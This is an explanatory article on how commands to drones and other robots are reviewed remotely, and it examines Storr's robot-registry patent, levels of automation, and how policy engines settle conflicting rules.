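# Remote review of robot commands: who decides whether a command is suitable

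## What it means to review a robot's commands from a distance

In command review, a person or system checks a command before a robot carries it out, and can approve, refuse or hold it. In remote command review, the check happens away from the robot, on a company's server, in a control room, or on the screen of someone who may never have seen the machine. Engineers have built or proposed these systems for drones, spacecraft, driverless taxis and household robots. The systems differ a good deal in who checks the command and what happens after a refusal. A patented design from C2 Systems is among the strictest, because a central registry must approve every command.

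### A landing at a farm

Suppose a farmer has ordered medicine for a sick calf, and a drone is delivering it from a veterinary supplier twenty kilometres away. A dispatcher at the supplier sends a command to land in the farmyard and release the parcel. The command goes first to a server that belongs to the drone's operator, whereas in the simplest system it would go straight to the drone.

The server stores the permissions, prohibitions and conditions for checking commands in a rules database. One entry might allow this supplier's dispatchers to order landings. Another might list the farmyard as a landing site between sunrise and sunset, with a wind limit of 10 metres per second. A program called the policy engine applies these entries to each command. It looks up the sender, action, place and time, fetches any other facts the conditions require, such as the latest wind reading, and returns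 a result.

That result can be a yes, a no or a deferral, which holds the command until more information arrives or a person decides. Say the rules require a picture of the yard less than five minutes old and the server has none. The drone circles and sends a new picture, and one of the operator's staff looks at it. She sees gravel and a parked trailer with plenty of room beside it, and she approves the landing. A reviewer is any person, rule program or AI model that makes the check, so the rule program and the staff member were both reviewers of this landing.

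The command now reaches the drone, whose flight computer makes its own check. It compares battery charge, height and the clear space underneath with its limits, and it may break off the descent if the drone has drifted over the trailer, even if the server approved the command. An on-board check like this can come before the remote one, after it or instead of it. *Telesystems*, Murphy's (2019) lecture slides for her textbook on AI robotics, describes a version called "guarded motion", in which the robot protects itself from the unintended consequences of human directives.

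Only then does the flight computer turn "land" into motor speeds, which it adjusts many times a second until the drone is on the ground. Nobody reviews those adjustments, and nobody could from a distance. Engineers call this general pattern supervisory control. In engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, which Murphy uses, people give directives intermittently and receive information continually, while a computer runs the fast loop between sensors and motors. Remote review therefore applies to whole commands, and their size matters because a reviewer who approves "land in the yard" also approves everything the flight computer does on the way down.

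### Approval, advice and remote driving

The woman at the screen judged whether a command that someone else had written was suitable. She did not choose the farmyard or fly the drone.

Her job would be different if the drone had stopped over the farm and sent a message asking whether the flat surface by the barn was a yard or a pond. Answering it, or suggesting the paddock as a better spot, would be remote assistance, in which a distant person answers a vehicle's questions or proposes a course without steering it. The vehicle's own software still determines whether and how to move. Robotaxi companies employ staff for this kind of work. In remote driving, the distant person directly controls the vehicle's motion. Here, she would land the drone using a joystick and a video feed.

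The three jobs place different demands on people and equipment. An approver needs enough information to judge one proposal, and can take a while if the drone can wait. An adviser has to understand why the machine is stuck. A remote driver needs a steady picture and a fast connection for as long as the vehicle is moving, because no one else is steering.

One person may do all three in an afternoon, and one machine may be controlled in several ways on a single trip. Murphy separates traded control, where human and robot take turns at different parts of a mission, from shared control, where both contribute at once. Her example is a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle's 1990s drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, in which the vehicle drove itself for 2,849 of 2,897 miles and humans took over for tasks such as getting on and off the interstate. Who was driving depended on the stretch of road, and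 control of a drone can likewise change during a flight.

### Four powers inside one question

More than one person can decide whether a command is suitable. Suppose the wind at the farm is blowing at 11 metres per second. The operator's safety manager set the limit at 10 and entered it in the database months ago. A software contractor runs the policy engine, which compares 11 with 10 and refuses the landing. The operator's duty supervisor reads the refusal, hears about the calf, and overrides it; an override is a decision that sets aside an earlier approval, refusal or rule. As the drone comes down, a child runs into the yard, and the farmer presses a stop button in the delivery app.

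Four parties each exercised a different power. The safety manager wrote the rule, the contractor's program applied it, the supervisor overrode the result, and the farmer stopped the robot.

The person who writes the rules has the widest influence. The safety manager's wind limit applies to every landing the company makes, though she sees none of them, and she may also have written the entry that lets a duty supervisor override it. A reviewer who applies a rule affects only the command at hand, and has little room for judgement when the rule is a number. If the entry instead read "no landing in unsafe wind", the reviewer would have to decide what "unsafe" meant, and would take over much of the rule-writer's power. Power shifts in a similar way when software sorts commands before a person looks at them. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) ask who holds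 the power when a machine gathers options for a human and can filter them, and the human has no other way of knowing what the options are. In the farm system, the staff member sees only the commands that the policy engine defers, so she never learns of any it wrongly approves.

A company could limit its supervisor's override to turning approvals into refusals, which would make her an extra safeguard. The supervisor at the farm could also turn refusals into approvals, so she could allow a dangerous command as well as correct for a rule that was too rigid.

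The stop button is the narrowest and most urgent of these powers. The farmer cannot make the drone land, but he can prevent it from landing if someone has worked out beforehand what "stop" means for a machine in the air. Cutting the motors would drop the drone on the child. Hovering or climbing away is more useful, and choosing between them again meant writing rules.

A company can give all four powers to one person, and a small operator probably would. But saying that a human "has the final decision" doesn't specify which of the four powers that person holds.

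### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

A reviewer's power also depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Approval by consent means the robot doesn't act until the reviewer says yes, while approval by exception means it acts unless the reviewer stops it in time.

A well-known precursor to this distinction is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It sets out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Most later writers quote a condensed list that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher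 Wickens published in 2000, and four of its levels are relevant to the drone.

| Level | Condensed wording of 2000 | The drone at the farm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The computer "suggests one alternative" | The software proposes the yard, and a person orders the landing |
| 5 | It "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | The drone waits above the yard for a yes |
| 6 | It "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The drone lands after twenty seconds unless the reviewer objects |
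| 7 | It "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The drone lands, and the reviewer gets a message |

Level 5 is approval by consent and level 6 is approval by exception. In the revised eight-step scale on PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an oil-industry reference page, the computer performs its chosen action "if human approves" at step 5 and "unless human disapproves" at step 6.

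The 1978 wording of level 6 gave the reviewer more time than the condensed one. In the original entry, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce with an addition of their own from level 8, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". By 2000, "plenty of time" had become "a restricted time". Three seconds to veto a landing would satisfy the later wording but hardly the earlier one.

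The original table also split a decision into separate functions, such as selecting an action, approving it and starting it. It had no function for stopping, as Johnson and colleagues point out, although level 6 makes little sense without one. SUPERMAN, an experimental manipulator system from the same laboratory, did have a stop button, which halted all movement until the operator signalled what to do next. The table had no place for writing rules either, because its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step" and a rule governs many steps.

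The scale is also limited for command review because it includes only two parties, a human and a computer that picks the action. In the farm system, a dispatcher picks the action, software and a person review it, and the drone carries it out. Critics have also objected to placing automation on a single line from low to high. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and recommends a high degree of both. A drone that flies and lands itself, with a farmer who can stop it at any moment, would be an example. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the levels in the original report were never meant to guide design. Levels 5 and 6 are still useful for asking what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond, but they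 are a poor measure of how much control anyone has.

Consent looks like the safer of the two, but it demands more of the operator's attention. In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) accept that having an operator monitor every action of an AI agent gives maximal safety, but object that the operator can then do nothing else. They propose that the agent ask permission only for critical actions, meaning potentially harmful ones. The drone, for example, might ask about landings but not about small changes of course. This reduces the operator's work, but something must now judge which actions are critical, and if it misses one, no human checks that command. Even monitoring every action doesn't give maximal safety when the reviewer is far from the machine, because a careful reviewer can still approve a bad command if the picture is poor.

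### What distance changes

A reviewer in the farmyard could walk around the trailer, hear the child and feel the wind, but a distant reviewer has only what the sensors send. Murphy compares the view to looking through a keyhole, and lists three kinds of perception that a remote operator needs. The operator must perceive the robot's own movements, such as the drone's tilt; the layout of the surroundings, such as where the barn and trailer are; and the position of the robot's body relative to those surroundings, such as how far the rotors are from an overhead wire. A sharp picture of the yard may show the layout but almost nothing about how close the drone's body is to the things around it, because the camera does not show the drone it hangs from.

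All of this contributes to situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around the machine and what is likely to happen next. Murphy blames much of its loss on poor displays and on manufacturers who assume that the human will make up for them.

The picture the reviewer sees is also out of date. Latency is the time information takes to travel between the robot and the reviewer, and it delays both the image and the approval. If the image takes half a second to arrive, the reviewer looks at it for ten seconds and her approval takes half a second to return, the drone begins its descent based on an image that is eleven seconds old. A child running at three metres a second covers 33 metres in that time. Most of the delay is the reviewer's thinking, so a faster network would help very little. It would help more if the drone scanned the area again with its sensors just before descending,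 or if the approval expired after a few seconds.

Sometimes the link is too slow for a person to intervene. Murphy gives the example of the DarkStar, an American reconnaissance drone that crashed in the 1990s. Its satellite relay caused a seven-second delay, the display suited engineers diagnosing faults afterwards better than pilots flying in real time, and the operators needed more time to break off from what they were doing. She concludes that even experts could not have taken control in time. The more a machine does by itself, the harder it is for a person to step in quickly and correctly, which Murphy calls the human out-of-the-loop control problem. Approval by exception has this problem because a veto requires a person to step in.

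Links also fail altogether, and what the drone does then depends on whether review works by consent or by exception. Under consent, a drone that has lost its connection waits, which is safe for as long as the battery lasts. Under exception, the drone lands when the twenty seconds run out, and nobody can object. A designer can reduce this risk by starting the clock only once the drone has confirmation that the reviewer received the notice, though the link may still drop a moment later. The farmer's stop button fails too if it works through the same server, but a direct radio signal from the yard to the drone would still work.

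Distance also has advantages. A server can check the landing against other flights in the area, the supplier's past orders and a weather warning for the next valley, none of which the drone's sensors or the farmer could detect. Distance also protects the operator, which was a large part of the case for undersea machines in the 1970s, when the alternative was often to send down a diver.

At the farm, however, distance protects the reviewer but not those near the drone. If the landing goes wrong, she may lose her job, but the rotors could injure the farmer, the child or the calf. Remote reviewers can still be careful, and a calm person in an office may well judge better than an anxious one in the yard. But because the people in the yard face the physical danger, they have a strong claim to the stop button, whoever holds the other three powers.

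## A patented registry that must approve every command

In the farm example, one company operated the drone, ran the server and employed the supervisor who could overrule it. In Storr's (2015) *System, Method, Computer Program And Data Signal For The Registration*, a separate organisation, the Robot Registry, runs the server and checks commands for many different owners' robots. An owner who wants a drone to land somewhere asks the registry, and the drone receives the command only if it passes a suitability check by the registry's computers. The design is mainly for robots in public spaces, where careless or malicious use puts strangers at risk.

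James Storr, an inventor in Melbourne, first applied for a patent in Australia in November 2012. The United States patent office published his American application in November 2015, with C2 Systems Limited of Hong Kong as the applicant. The office granted it as patent number 10,272,570 on 30 April 2019, according to *James Robert Storr*, Patent Leaderboard's list of his patents.

A patent describes a design, but it doesn't show that anyone built the system or that it works. Examiners check whether an invention is new, not obvious, and described well enough for a skilled engineer to make it, but they rarely ask to see a working machine. Storr supplies flowcharts and lists of databases, but no trial, error rate or measured delay. He asserts that filtering commands through a central server greatly reduces "illegal, immoral or accidental use" of robots, but offers no evidence. The text is more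 useful as a plan, because it covers who registers, who pays and who can take a robot away from its owner.

### Accounts, policies and databases

To join the registry, a robot's owner opens an account, or obtains what Storr calls an "eLicence", and may have to pass an identity check. One licence covers any number of robots, but each robot is registered separately. Storr compares this licence with those people need to drive cars, fly aircraft or own guns. He is particularly worried about children using their parents' robots.

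The policy engine holds a set of policies for each robot, covering what it is able and allowed to do. These come from the law, the robot's limits and the owner, who might want a drone never to fly at night. The engine vets the owner's policies before they take effect, so that the server keeps "ultimate control" of the robot. The registry then sends the policies to the robot as a base set of guidelines that the robot can't breach.

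The server can consult twelve databases to judge a command. Eight of them matter most for a delivery like the one to the farm, and any of the eight could give the server a reason to refuse the command.

| Database | What it holds | A possible reason to refuse the landing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Identities, linked robots, special permissions | The dispatcher has no valid account |
| Ineligible parties | People and robots barred from certain tasks | The sender is under the legal age |
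| Registered robots | Registrations and outstanding orders | The drone has missed an inspection |
| Apps and functions | Approved and unapproved software | The delivery app lacks approval |
| Operational spaces | Places open or closed to particular robots | The yard lies in a closed zone |
| Payloads | Permitted cargo | This drone may not carry medicines |
| Diagnostic tests | Checks that a robot must pass | The battery is too weak for the trip |
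| Clearance codes | Permissions already issued | The sender is reusing an old code |

The other four databases hold manufacturers' specifications, approved and past journeys, surveillance images, and "Profiles", which are digital likenesses that let a robot recognise a registered person or object.

### Three paths for a command

Each robot contains a "regulating chip", which may be hardware or software. The chip acts on the registry's behalf, and the robot's motors receive only what it passes on. A command can take one of three paths, and the path determines where it is reviewed.

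Normally, the dispatcher's command goes to the server, which assesses it and may approve it in principle, subject to tests of the robot. The server sends the tests to the chip, which runs them and returns the results. The server can request more rounds of testing before it approves or rejects the command. If it approves the command, it sends it to the robot, and the chip lets it through.

The tests identify the robot and its user, check for signs of hacking, and confirm that the registration will stay valid until the job is over. They also compare fuel and cargo weight with what the job needs. If a drone handles more sluggishly than usual, that can count as evidence of an illicit payload. Storr wants some tests at random times as well as on fixed dates, because owners can damage a robot without noticing.

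Nearly all of the registry's tests concern the robot and its user. They would show that a drone was working properly, legally registered and carrying the right parcel, but it could still land on a parked trailer. In the farm system of the previous section, the server delayed the landing until someone had seen a fresh picture of the yard.

Commands can also go to the robot first. The chip assesses each command, runs any tests and drops those it predicts the server will refuse. It forwards the rest to the server, which makes the final decision. Storr sees this as a way to spare the server pointless traffic. He doesn't discuss the drawback that the server never receives the commands the chip drops, so the registry may not detect that a chip is too strict.

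The robot can generate its own command on this path. In Storr's example, a robot detects bad weather and must request approval for a detour because it is a new route. That may be reasonable for a distant storm, but it is much less reasonable when a gust is already pushing a drone towards a power line. Storr mentions collision-avoidance equipment elsewhere, and the diagnostic tests check that each robot has a "default failure" protocol, but he doesn't explain which emergency movements a robot may make without approval.

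The last path is for a robot that can't reach the server, perhaps because it is out of range. The chip then assesses the command in the server's place, as well as it can. If the robot has gone too long without contact, the chip can refuse or limit the command. For example, if someone orders a robot to travel around an area and film it, the chip might let it move only within a set radius of its home base, or keep it out of public spaces.

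This is more flexible than waiting for approval when the link is broken, because the robot can keep working within limits that tighten as its instructions age. But Storr gives neither the time limit nor the radius, and his example concerns a robot that hasn't set off yet. A drone that passes the time limit twenty kilometres from home can't obey a rule to stay within two kilometres of home. The chip may also be using old rules. If the registry closed the farmyard to drones at noon and the drone last made contact at eleven, the chip will still approve the landing.

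The registry approves every command only in Storr's main version, and only while the robot is connected. Storr writes that no action can go ahead without first passing through the registry's platform, but he then describes an offline chip that approves actions on its own. He also allows for versions in which owners send instructions straight to their robots and the registry supplies only privacy restrictions.

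### Clearance codes and the audit trail

After the server approves a task and the robot passes its tests, the registry issues a clearance code. If the robot fails, it gets no code and the request ends. In some versions the code accompanies a command as proof of permission, and in others it is the signal that starts the robot moving.

The registry records the robot that received each code, the user, the task, and the time of issue. It never reuses a code, or does so only after a quarantine period. Otherwise, someone who recorded an approval could send it again later. The patent claims also cover sending the code to the server separately from the command, so someone who intercepted one message would still lack the other.

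Clearance codes can also work against the owner's wishes. Storr notes that the module that issues them may cause a robot to carry out a task no user proposed, so the system can issue commands as well as filter the owner's.

The server keeps an audit trail of every action and of all the data that robots send back. The trail includes the robot's make and model, its flight plans and earlier approvals, its positions with times and dates, and its instrument readings. After a crash in the farmyard, investigators could use it to reconstruct the flight and find the approval. They would have more trouble finding out why the server approved the landing, because Storr's list of what the trail contains, though open-ended, doesn't mention the reasons for a decision or the version of the rules that the server applied. He also doesn't say who may read the trail.

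### A landing request at Craig's farm

Storr's worked example is a delivery to a farm. A user or service provider sends the registry a short message in JSON, a text format for exchanging structured data. The message names the recipient, Mr Craig Smith, and gives his address as 1 John St, Craig's farm. It also includes coordinates in the far west of New South Wales (latitude −32.118056, longitude 141.923447) and a space for other data. The server rejects the message if it doesn't follow the required format.

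Next, the server checks whether the landing point falls within an exclusion zone, an area that some or all robots must keep out of. The record for each zone contains:

- a three-dimensional volume, fixed to the earth's surface by satellite coordinates and altitudes
- the times of day when the zone applies
- the dates when it applies
- the robots it applies to, such as those above a certain size or speed
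- an explanation
- the person or body that asked for it

If the landing point is in a zone, the server refuses the request and offers alternatives, such as the nearest safe point or abandoning the trip. Otherwise it sends a confirmation.

Suppose Craig has sheep lambing near the house, and has registered a zone that covers the yard up to 120 metres. The zone applies to drones heavier than five kilograms, from six in the evening to six in the morning throughout August. At 5.40 p.m. on 10 August, a supplier asks to land an eight-kilogram drone in the yard. The place, date and type of drone all match the zone, but the time doesn't, so the server could approve the request. But if the flight takes half an hour, the drone will arrive at 6.10, when the zone is in force.

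To get this right, the server needs the drone's arrival time and weight, but the sample message includes neither. The server could look up the weight in the robot's registration and estimate the arrival time from its flight plan, but for this check Storr describes only a comparison of places. In a separate route check, the system compares the robot's travel plan with the zones and steers the path around any conflict.

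The exclusion check also allows a robot to land anywhere the database doesn't prohibit, including a farmyard that nobody has entered. Elsewhere in the design, by contrast, a robot stays where it is unless it has a clearance code. The "nearest safe point" may be safe only in the sense that it lies outside every listed zone, so it could be in an unlisted pond.

### Who can close a piece of sky

Aviation and defence departments, "LEO groups" (presumably law enforcement), companies and private individuals can submit exclusion zones. They enter the coordinates in a web form, draw a loop on a map, or send the data automatically from their own software. The registry validates the data and approves the zone. Its staff can edit the entries, or a program can automatically determine whether a zone is suitable.

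Individuals can also ask for two milder restrictions. "Shrouding" blurs or blocks what a robot's camera records of a place or person, and "ghosting" stops the robot's display from identifying someone. Storr imagines a resident who doesn't want drones looking into an apartment. The resident finds the building on a map, drags a rectangle over the windows and balconies, and accepts the payment terms. The registry reviews the application, consulting third parties where relevant, and can approve it, refuse it or propose changes. Once everyone concerned accepts, the registry sends an invoice, and it updates the database only after the resident has paid.

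A private person may have to pay for the power to write a rule. A neighbour who can't afford shrouding has the same drones outside their windows but no such protection. It is unclear whether a defence department would also have to pay.

Storr anticipates that people will abuse this. Someone might close the airspace over a rival's warehouse, for example. As one safeguard, the map may offer people only places that they own, control or hold title to. As another, if a stranger still closes a space, the registry may let the rightful occupants' robots override the restriction. The first safeguard is hard to apply to a tenant, who controls an apartment but doesn't appear on the title. The second helps only the occupants' own robots, so the owner of the warehouse could send out a drone, but a supplier's delivery would be turned back unless the supplier had a waiver.

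Waivers exempt a particular person or robot from a restriction. They can cover people registered at an address, researchers and governments, and deliveries approved by someone with a stake in the place. Craig, for example, could let in the supplier's drone during lambing. Storr also proposes waivers for parents who want a robot to watch over their children. Parents would apply to the registry, perhaps supply a Profile of the child, and use an approved app. These waivers could override both exclusion zones and shrouding.

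This creates a conflict between a resident who has paid to keep cameras off a balcony and a parent who has permission to film a child walking past it. The parent's waiver seems to override the resident's restriction, although Storr reserves waivers for "very select circumstances". He doesn't say whether the resident would be told.

### The registry's hold on the four powers

The registry has a part in writing the rules, applying them, overriding the results and stopping robots, and usually the largest part.

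The registry, lawmakers, public bodies, zone applicants and owners can all write rules, but a rule ordinarily takes effect only after the registry accepts it. Storr describes one exception, a version in which someone sends a restriction directly to a robot's chip and the chip approves it without consulting the server. This could help a fire crew that needs drones out of the way at once, but someone impersonating a fire crew could also use it.

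Software applies the rules to commands almost entirely on its own. The registry's staff mainly manage the zones and the system as a whole, and no one has a role like that of the staff member who examined a picture of the yard. A rule such as "no landing in unsafe wind" would therefore need a numerical wind limit before the policy engine could use it.

A central controller supervises the other parts of the server and handles overrides. It can run automatically or take instructions from a person. If someone has broken into the system, for instance, a human operator can cancel any clearance already given to a robot. Under Storr's definition, the controller can override any module, so it could also turn a refusal into an approval. He doesn't say who may operate the controller or whether a second person must agree.

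The seizure protocol overrides all earlier commands to a robot, whoever gave them, and replaces them with orders from the registry or a "governing body", which might send the robot to a police pound. A seizure can begin with an independent request, or after a scanning station detects something suspicious on board a passing robot. The registry can hide the station's location from the owner by restricting what the robot records and reports on the way there.

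Robots that never joined the registry are harder to seize, because they may not obey its signals. To find them, Storr proposes that the registry identify every robot in an area and rule out those it has cleared. Any robot left would be a "rogue". Customers' own robots, such as parcel delivery drones, would help by reporting what their sensors picked up. The registry could then send a policing robot to follow the rogue home, catch it in a net, jam its signals or disable it with a projectile.

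The registry can also issue fines, so the same organisation would license owners, approve their commands, watch for offences, impose penalties and confiscate machines. Concentrating these powers makes the system simpler to enforce, but an owner who thinks the registry has made a mistake would have to deal with the registry at every step. It also makes a break-in more dangerous. The design includes encryption, firewalls and private network connections, but an intruder who reached the central controller or the seizure protocol could command every connected robot at once.

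The owner has much less power. Storr states that the end user never has direct access to the robot. When a command goes to the robot first, the owner's phone communicates with the robot, but the message must pass through the chip before it reaches the motors. Storr describes no separate stop button for the owner, so an order to stop presumably needs review too.

He describes none for bystanders either. The closest substitute is an exclusion zone that moves with a person. Someone could carry a transmitter, and robots that received its signal would keep clear. A robot might also recognise a person's registered Profile and create a zone around them. The child who ran into the farmyard would have some protection only if she was carrying the transmitter, or if her parents had registered her and the drone's camera recognised her in time.

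### From "remote" to "remote or local"

A patent's legal scope depends on its claims, the numbered statements that define the invention. This patent's claims changed between the application and the grant in a way that matters for remote review.

The main claim of 2015 covered a computing device "in communication with and remote to a robotic device". The module that sent the commands also had to be remote from the computing device. The computing device would review each command, together with identifying information, against a database, and the command would be "provided to" the robot only if it was suitable. This computing device is the registry's server, which is between the owner and the robot.

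In the granted patent, *System, method, computer program and data signal for the registration*, the computing device and the source of the commands may each be "remote or local" to the robot, so the reviewer could be a chip inside the robot. The wording also changed from the command being "provided to" the robot to the robot being "caused to" execute it. This suits a local reviewer better, because a command that has reached the chip has already reached the robot.

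The granted claim also requires the computer to check whether the command is associated with the identifying information in the database. A landing order for a registered drone might pass if it came from a registered dispatcher but fail if it came from a stranger. The final condition covers only suitability, however, so the claim doesn't expressly block a command that fails this check. A designer would presumably treat such a command as unsuitable.

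In both versions, the identifying information need only describe one characteristic of the robot, the user "or" the environment. A system that had the drone's serial number but no information about the farmyard would meet that requirement. Both also allow a command to go ahead "only if" it is suitable, which leaves the reviewer free to refuse a suitable command for some other reason.

The granted claims now make distance optional, so they can't support an argument that review has to be remote. Storr does give practical reasons for preferring a remote server. It can supervise the robot from outside, run diagnostic services and send updates more often. It also receives commands directly from the user, so nothing gets "lost in translation" on the way through the robot. These are reasons for keeping the robot connected to a server, and they would apply equally if the server advised and the robot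 made the final decision.

### What the design leaves undecided

The registry's decisions depend on whether a command is "suitable", but Storr never defines the word. He comes closest in a patent claim where the computer checks whether a command belongs to a stored set of suitable commands, which leaves whoever compiled the set to decide what is suitable. For restrictions, he lists questions for the assessor, including "Is the exclusion zone suitable?" and "Is the waiver or exemption suitable?", but gives no standard for answering them. He also marks the assessment step as optional.

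A drone that carries insulin to a remote house might have to cross a paid privacy zone. The registry could classify the flight as unsuitable because it breaks a rule, or as suitable because the insulin does more good than the rule. Someone has to decide which answer to use, since a policy engine can apply either.

Storr leaves the ranking of the rule-makers almost as open. A seizure overrides all earlier commands, the controller can overrule the other modules, and the rightful occupants of a place can override a stranger's zone. Beyond that, Storr has each new restriction checked for consistency with the others but doesn't explain what happens if it fails. For example, an aviation department might want a corridor kept open over a town where a company has closed part of the airspace, or the registry and a governing body might send a seized robot to different places. Computer scientists have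 developed formal methods for settling conflicts between rules, but the patent doesn't use one.

People have few ways to challenge the registry's decisions. A user whose landing is refused gets alternative sites, and an applicant for a zone may receive proposed amendments. Someone who isn't eligible for an account can register to find out about eligibility later. All of these responses come from the registry itself. Storr describes no outside body that could hear an appeal and no deadline for a reply. The flowchart for a seizure ends when the seizure is complete, and Storr gives no procedure for getting back a robot that the registry seized by mistake.

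Liability is the last gap, and the design widens it in one respect. Storr counts it as an advantage that owners would no longer have to assume full responsibility for what their robots do. Manufacturers and other providers would also face less legal exposure, because the registry would distribute vital updates. He doesn't say who would take on the responsibility that both groups give up. The registry is the obvious candidate, since it tests the robot, approves the command and claims ultimate control, but he never commits it to paying for the damage if an approved landing injures someone.

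## How a database of rules settles who may order what

Storr's registry has to judge whether a command is suitable, a word his patent never defines. Engineers can make the judgement more exact by treating it as a function, a procedure that takes a fixed set of facts and returns one result:

decision = f(command, sender, robot, place, time, rules)

The result is a decision to approve, defer or refuse the command. In the farm delivery, the command is to land and release the parcel, the sender is the supplier's dispatcher, and the rules include the wind limit and the list of landing sites. Changing one fact can change the result, so the dispatcher may be allowed to land the drone in the yard at noon but not at midnight.

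### The same facts, the same answer

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a detailed version of this function. Fatmi, who works for the company Faramesh Labs, designed the system for software agents that send emails, issue refunds or change cloud servers, but the logic also fits robots. The function takes the proposed action, the rules in force and the current state of the system. The action includes its sender and target, and the state includes spending totals, environmental conditions and any human approvals. The function returns "permit", "defer" or "deny", and the action runs only after a "permit".

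The function must always return the same result for identical inputs. This is difficult because one command can arrive in several forms. One dispatcher's app might give the landing site as coordinates and another's as "Craig's farm", so a rule about that farm could match one message and miss the other. Fatmi therefore converts each request into a standard form before applying any rules, but the conversion can't make a vague command such as "Land by the barn" more precise.

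Each decision also leaves a record containing the version of the rules, the result, the time, and digital fingerprints of the action and the state. With these records, a drone operator who wanted to raise the wind limit from 10 to 12 metres per second could run last year's commands through the new rules and see which results changed. The operator would also have to keep the original wind readings, because nobody can recover them from a fingerprint.

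### Permissions for roles and for circumstances

The simplest permissions depend on the sender's role. *Server Connectivity Control for Tele-Presence Robot*, a patent application for robots that carry cameras, describes a server whose database lists which groups of control stations may connect to which groups of robots. Someone at a manager's station can edit the groups. According to the patent abstracts that IPIQ lists, the same system grants control of a robot separately from access to its sound and pictures, so a trainee could watch through a robot's camera without being able to steer it. The system can also limit a connection to a set time window.

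Permission can also depend on what other people are doing. Another system in the IPIQ listing refuses an operator's request for a robot that a different operator already controls. Both operators may have the right role, but letting them steer the robot at the same time would be dangerous.

Roles don't account for wind or obstacles, so a designer also needs rules about circumstances. *Program executing method, system and program processing unit for robot* (Sugawara, 2003), a patent for the Japanese electronics company NEC, combines both kinds of rule. Its example is a household robot that talks to people, moves around a room and runs programs from outside sources. Each rejection rule pairs a command with conditions, which can be based on the program's author, how the program reached the robot, the sensor readings, the numbers in the command and the robot's recent actions.

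In the worked example, a program called "find a person", written by a programmer named Tom, orders the robot to move forward 30 centimetres at 10 centimetres per second. The front sensor measures only 20 centimetres of clear space. One rule rejects forward movement when anything is within 50 centimetres and the programmer isn't NEC, so the robot doesn't move. An order to move backward at the same speed is accepted. Another rule stops a program from switching the television on or off if it has already done so three times in ten seconds.

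The condition about the programmer is a weakness because a program by NEC could drive the robot at the same obstacle without triggering the rule. Trust in the author is a good reason to let someone use a robot, but it doesn't replace a check for obstacles.

Sugawara also describes rules that change a command instead of rejecting it. One reduces the robot's speed to 5 centimetres per second but leaves the commanded distance unchanged. In the example, the robot would still try to move 30 centimetres with 20 centimetres of room, so it would hit the obstacle, but more slowly. Changing commands also lets the reviewer make the robot carry out an order that its sender never gave. Fatmi doesn't allow this, and the function can't suggest alternatives.

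### When no rule applies

In Sugawara's system, a command with no matching rule goes ahead. The example file contains rules only about moving, so commands to turn or to operate the television are not checked. Sugawara chose default approval so that people could add new programs without losing functions. Fatmi chose default refusal, so a missing rule, a crash or a timeout results in "deny".

Under default approval, someone who forgets to write a prohibition has allowed the action, and may learn of the mistake only after an accident. Default refusal blocks a harmless action if someone forgets to write a permission, but the sender will probably complain. Such mistakes are easier to find and usually less serious, which is a strong argument for default refusal where a robot could hurt someone.

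But refusing a command isn't always safe for a robot. A drone that isn't allowed to land stays in the air with a draining battery, whereas refusing a refund just leaves the money where it is. A designer who has the software refuse commands by default must therefore also decide what the robot does after a refusal, and approve enough of those fallback actions in advance.

### One landing under three orders of precedence

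Often the difficulty is that several rules apply at once. Suppose a rural district has these rules on file:

- A landowner bans all drone landings on her property.
- The aviation authority allows drones to land anywhere in the district.
- The ambulance service holds a waiver from the district council that allows its drones to land on her property during emergencies.

Two requests arrive at 2 p.m. The ambulance service wants to land a drone carrying a defibrillator for a collapsed farm worker. A shop wants to land one carrying boots for another worker. The ban and the authority's permission apply to both, but the waiver applies only to the ambulance drone.

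One option is to let any matching prohibition override every permission. The policy engine then finds the landowner's ban and refuses both drones. The waiver has no effect because it only adds a permission.

Another option is that the most specific rule wins. One rule is more specific than another if it covers only some of the cases that the other covers. The ban covers one property in the district, so it overrides the authority's general permission and blocks the boots. The waiver covers only some landings on that property, so it overrides the ban and allows the defibrillator.

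The engine could also follow the rule with the highest-ranked author. If the aviation authority ranks above the council, and the council above the landowner, the authority's permission overrides the ban and both drones may land, so the ambulance service doesn't need its waiver.

| Precedence rule | Defibrillator | Boots | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal wins | Refuse | Refuse | The landowner's ban |
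| Most specific rule wins | Approve | Refuse | The waiver, then the ban |
| Highest-ranked author wins | Approve | Approve | The authority's permission |

The landowner, authority and council wrote the same rules in every row, so whoever chose the precedence rule decided whether the defibrillator reached the worker. That person may have made the choice years earlier, without thinking about ambulances. In a registry like Storr's, it could be an engineer filling in a configuration file.

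Each way of settling conflicts between rules also rewards a different tactic. If prohibitions override permissions, anyone who may write a prohibition has a veto. If the most specific rule wins, the landowner can override the waiver with a narrower ban on ambulance drones in her front paddock during emergencies. If the highest-ranked party's rule wins, people will argue over the ranking instead, and putting the landowner at the top would keep out both drones.

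Sometimes neither of two conflicting rules is more specific than the other. If the council's waiver covered emergencies throughout the district, for example, the ban would cover a smaller area, but the waiver would apply to fewer senders and purposes. The designer would then need a tie-breaker, such as deferring to a person.

It is also unclear what the aviation authority meant by "allows", and someone had to decide which meaning to enter in the database. The authority may have meant only that it had no objection, which wouldn't give anyone a right to use private land. In that case its rule doesn't conflict with the ban, and only the council's waiver does. The council still outranks the landowner, so even if the highest-ranked author wins, only the defibrillator may land, not the boots.

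Fatmi's guarantee of consistent answers doesn't settle any of this, because the design leaves the rules' content and order of precedence to whoever writes them. A policy engine could refuse the defibrillator every time and still meet the guarantee.

### Approval as a fact in the record

A human reviewer can also enter the process at different points. In Fatmi's design, a person's approval of a deferred action changes the recorded state but doesn't release the action. The function then applies the rules again.

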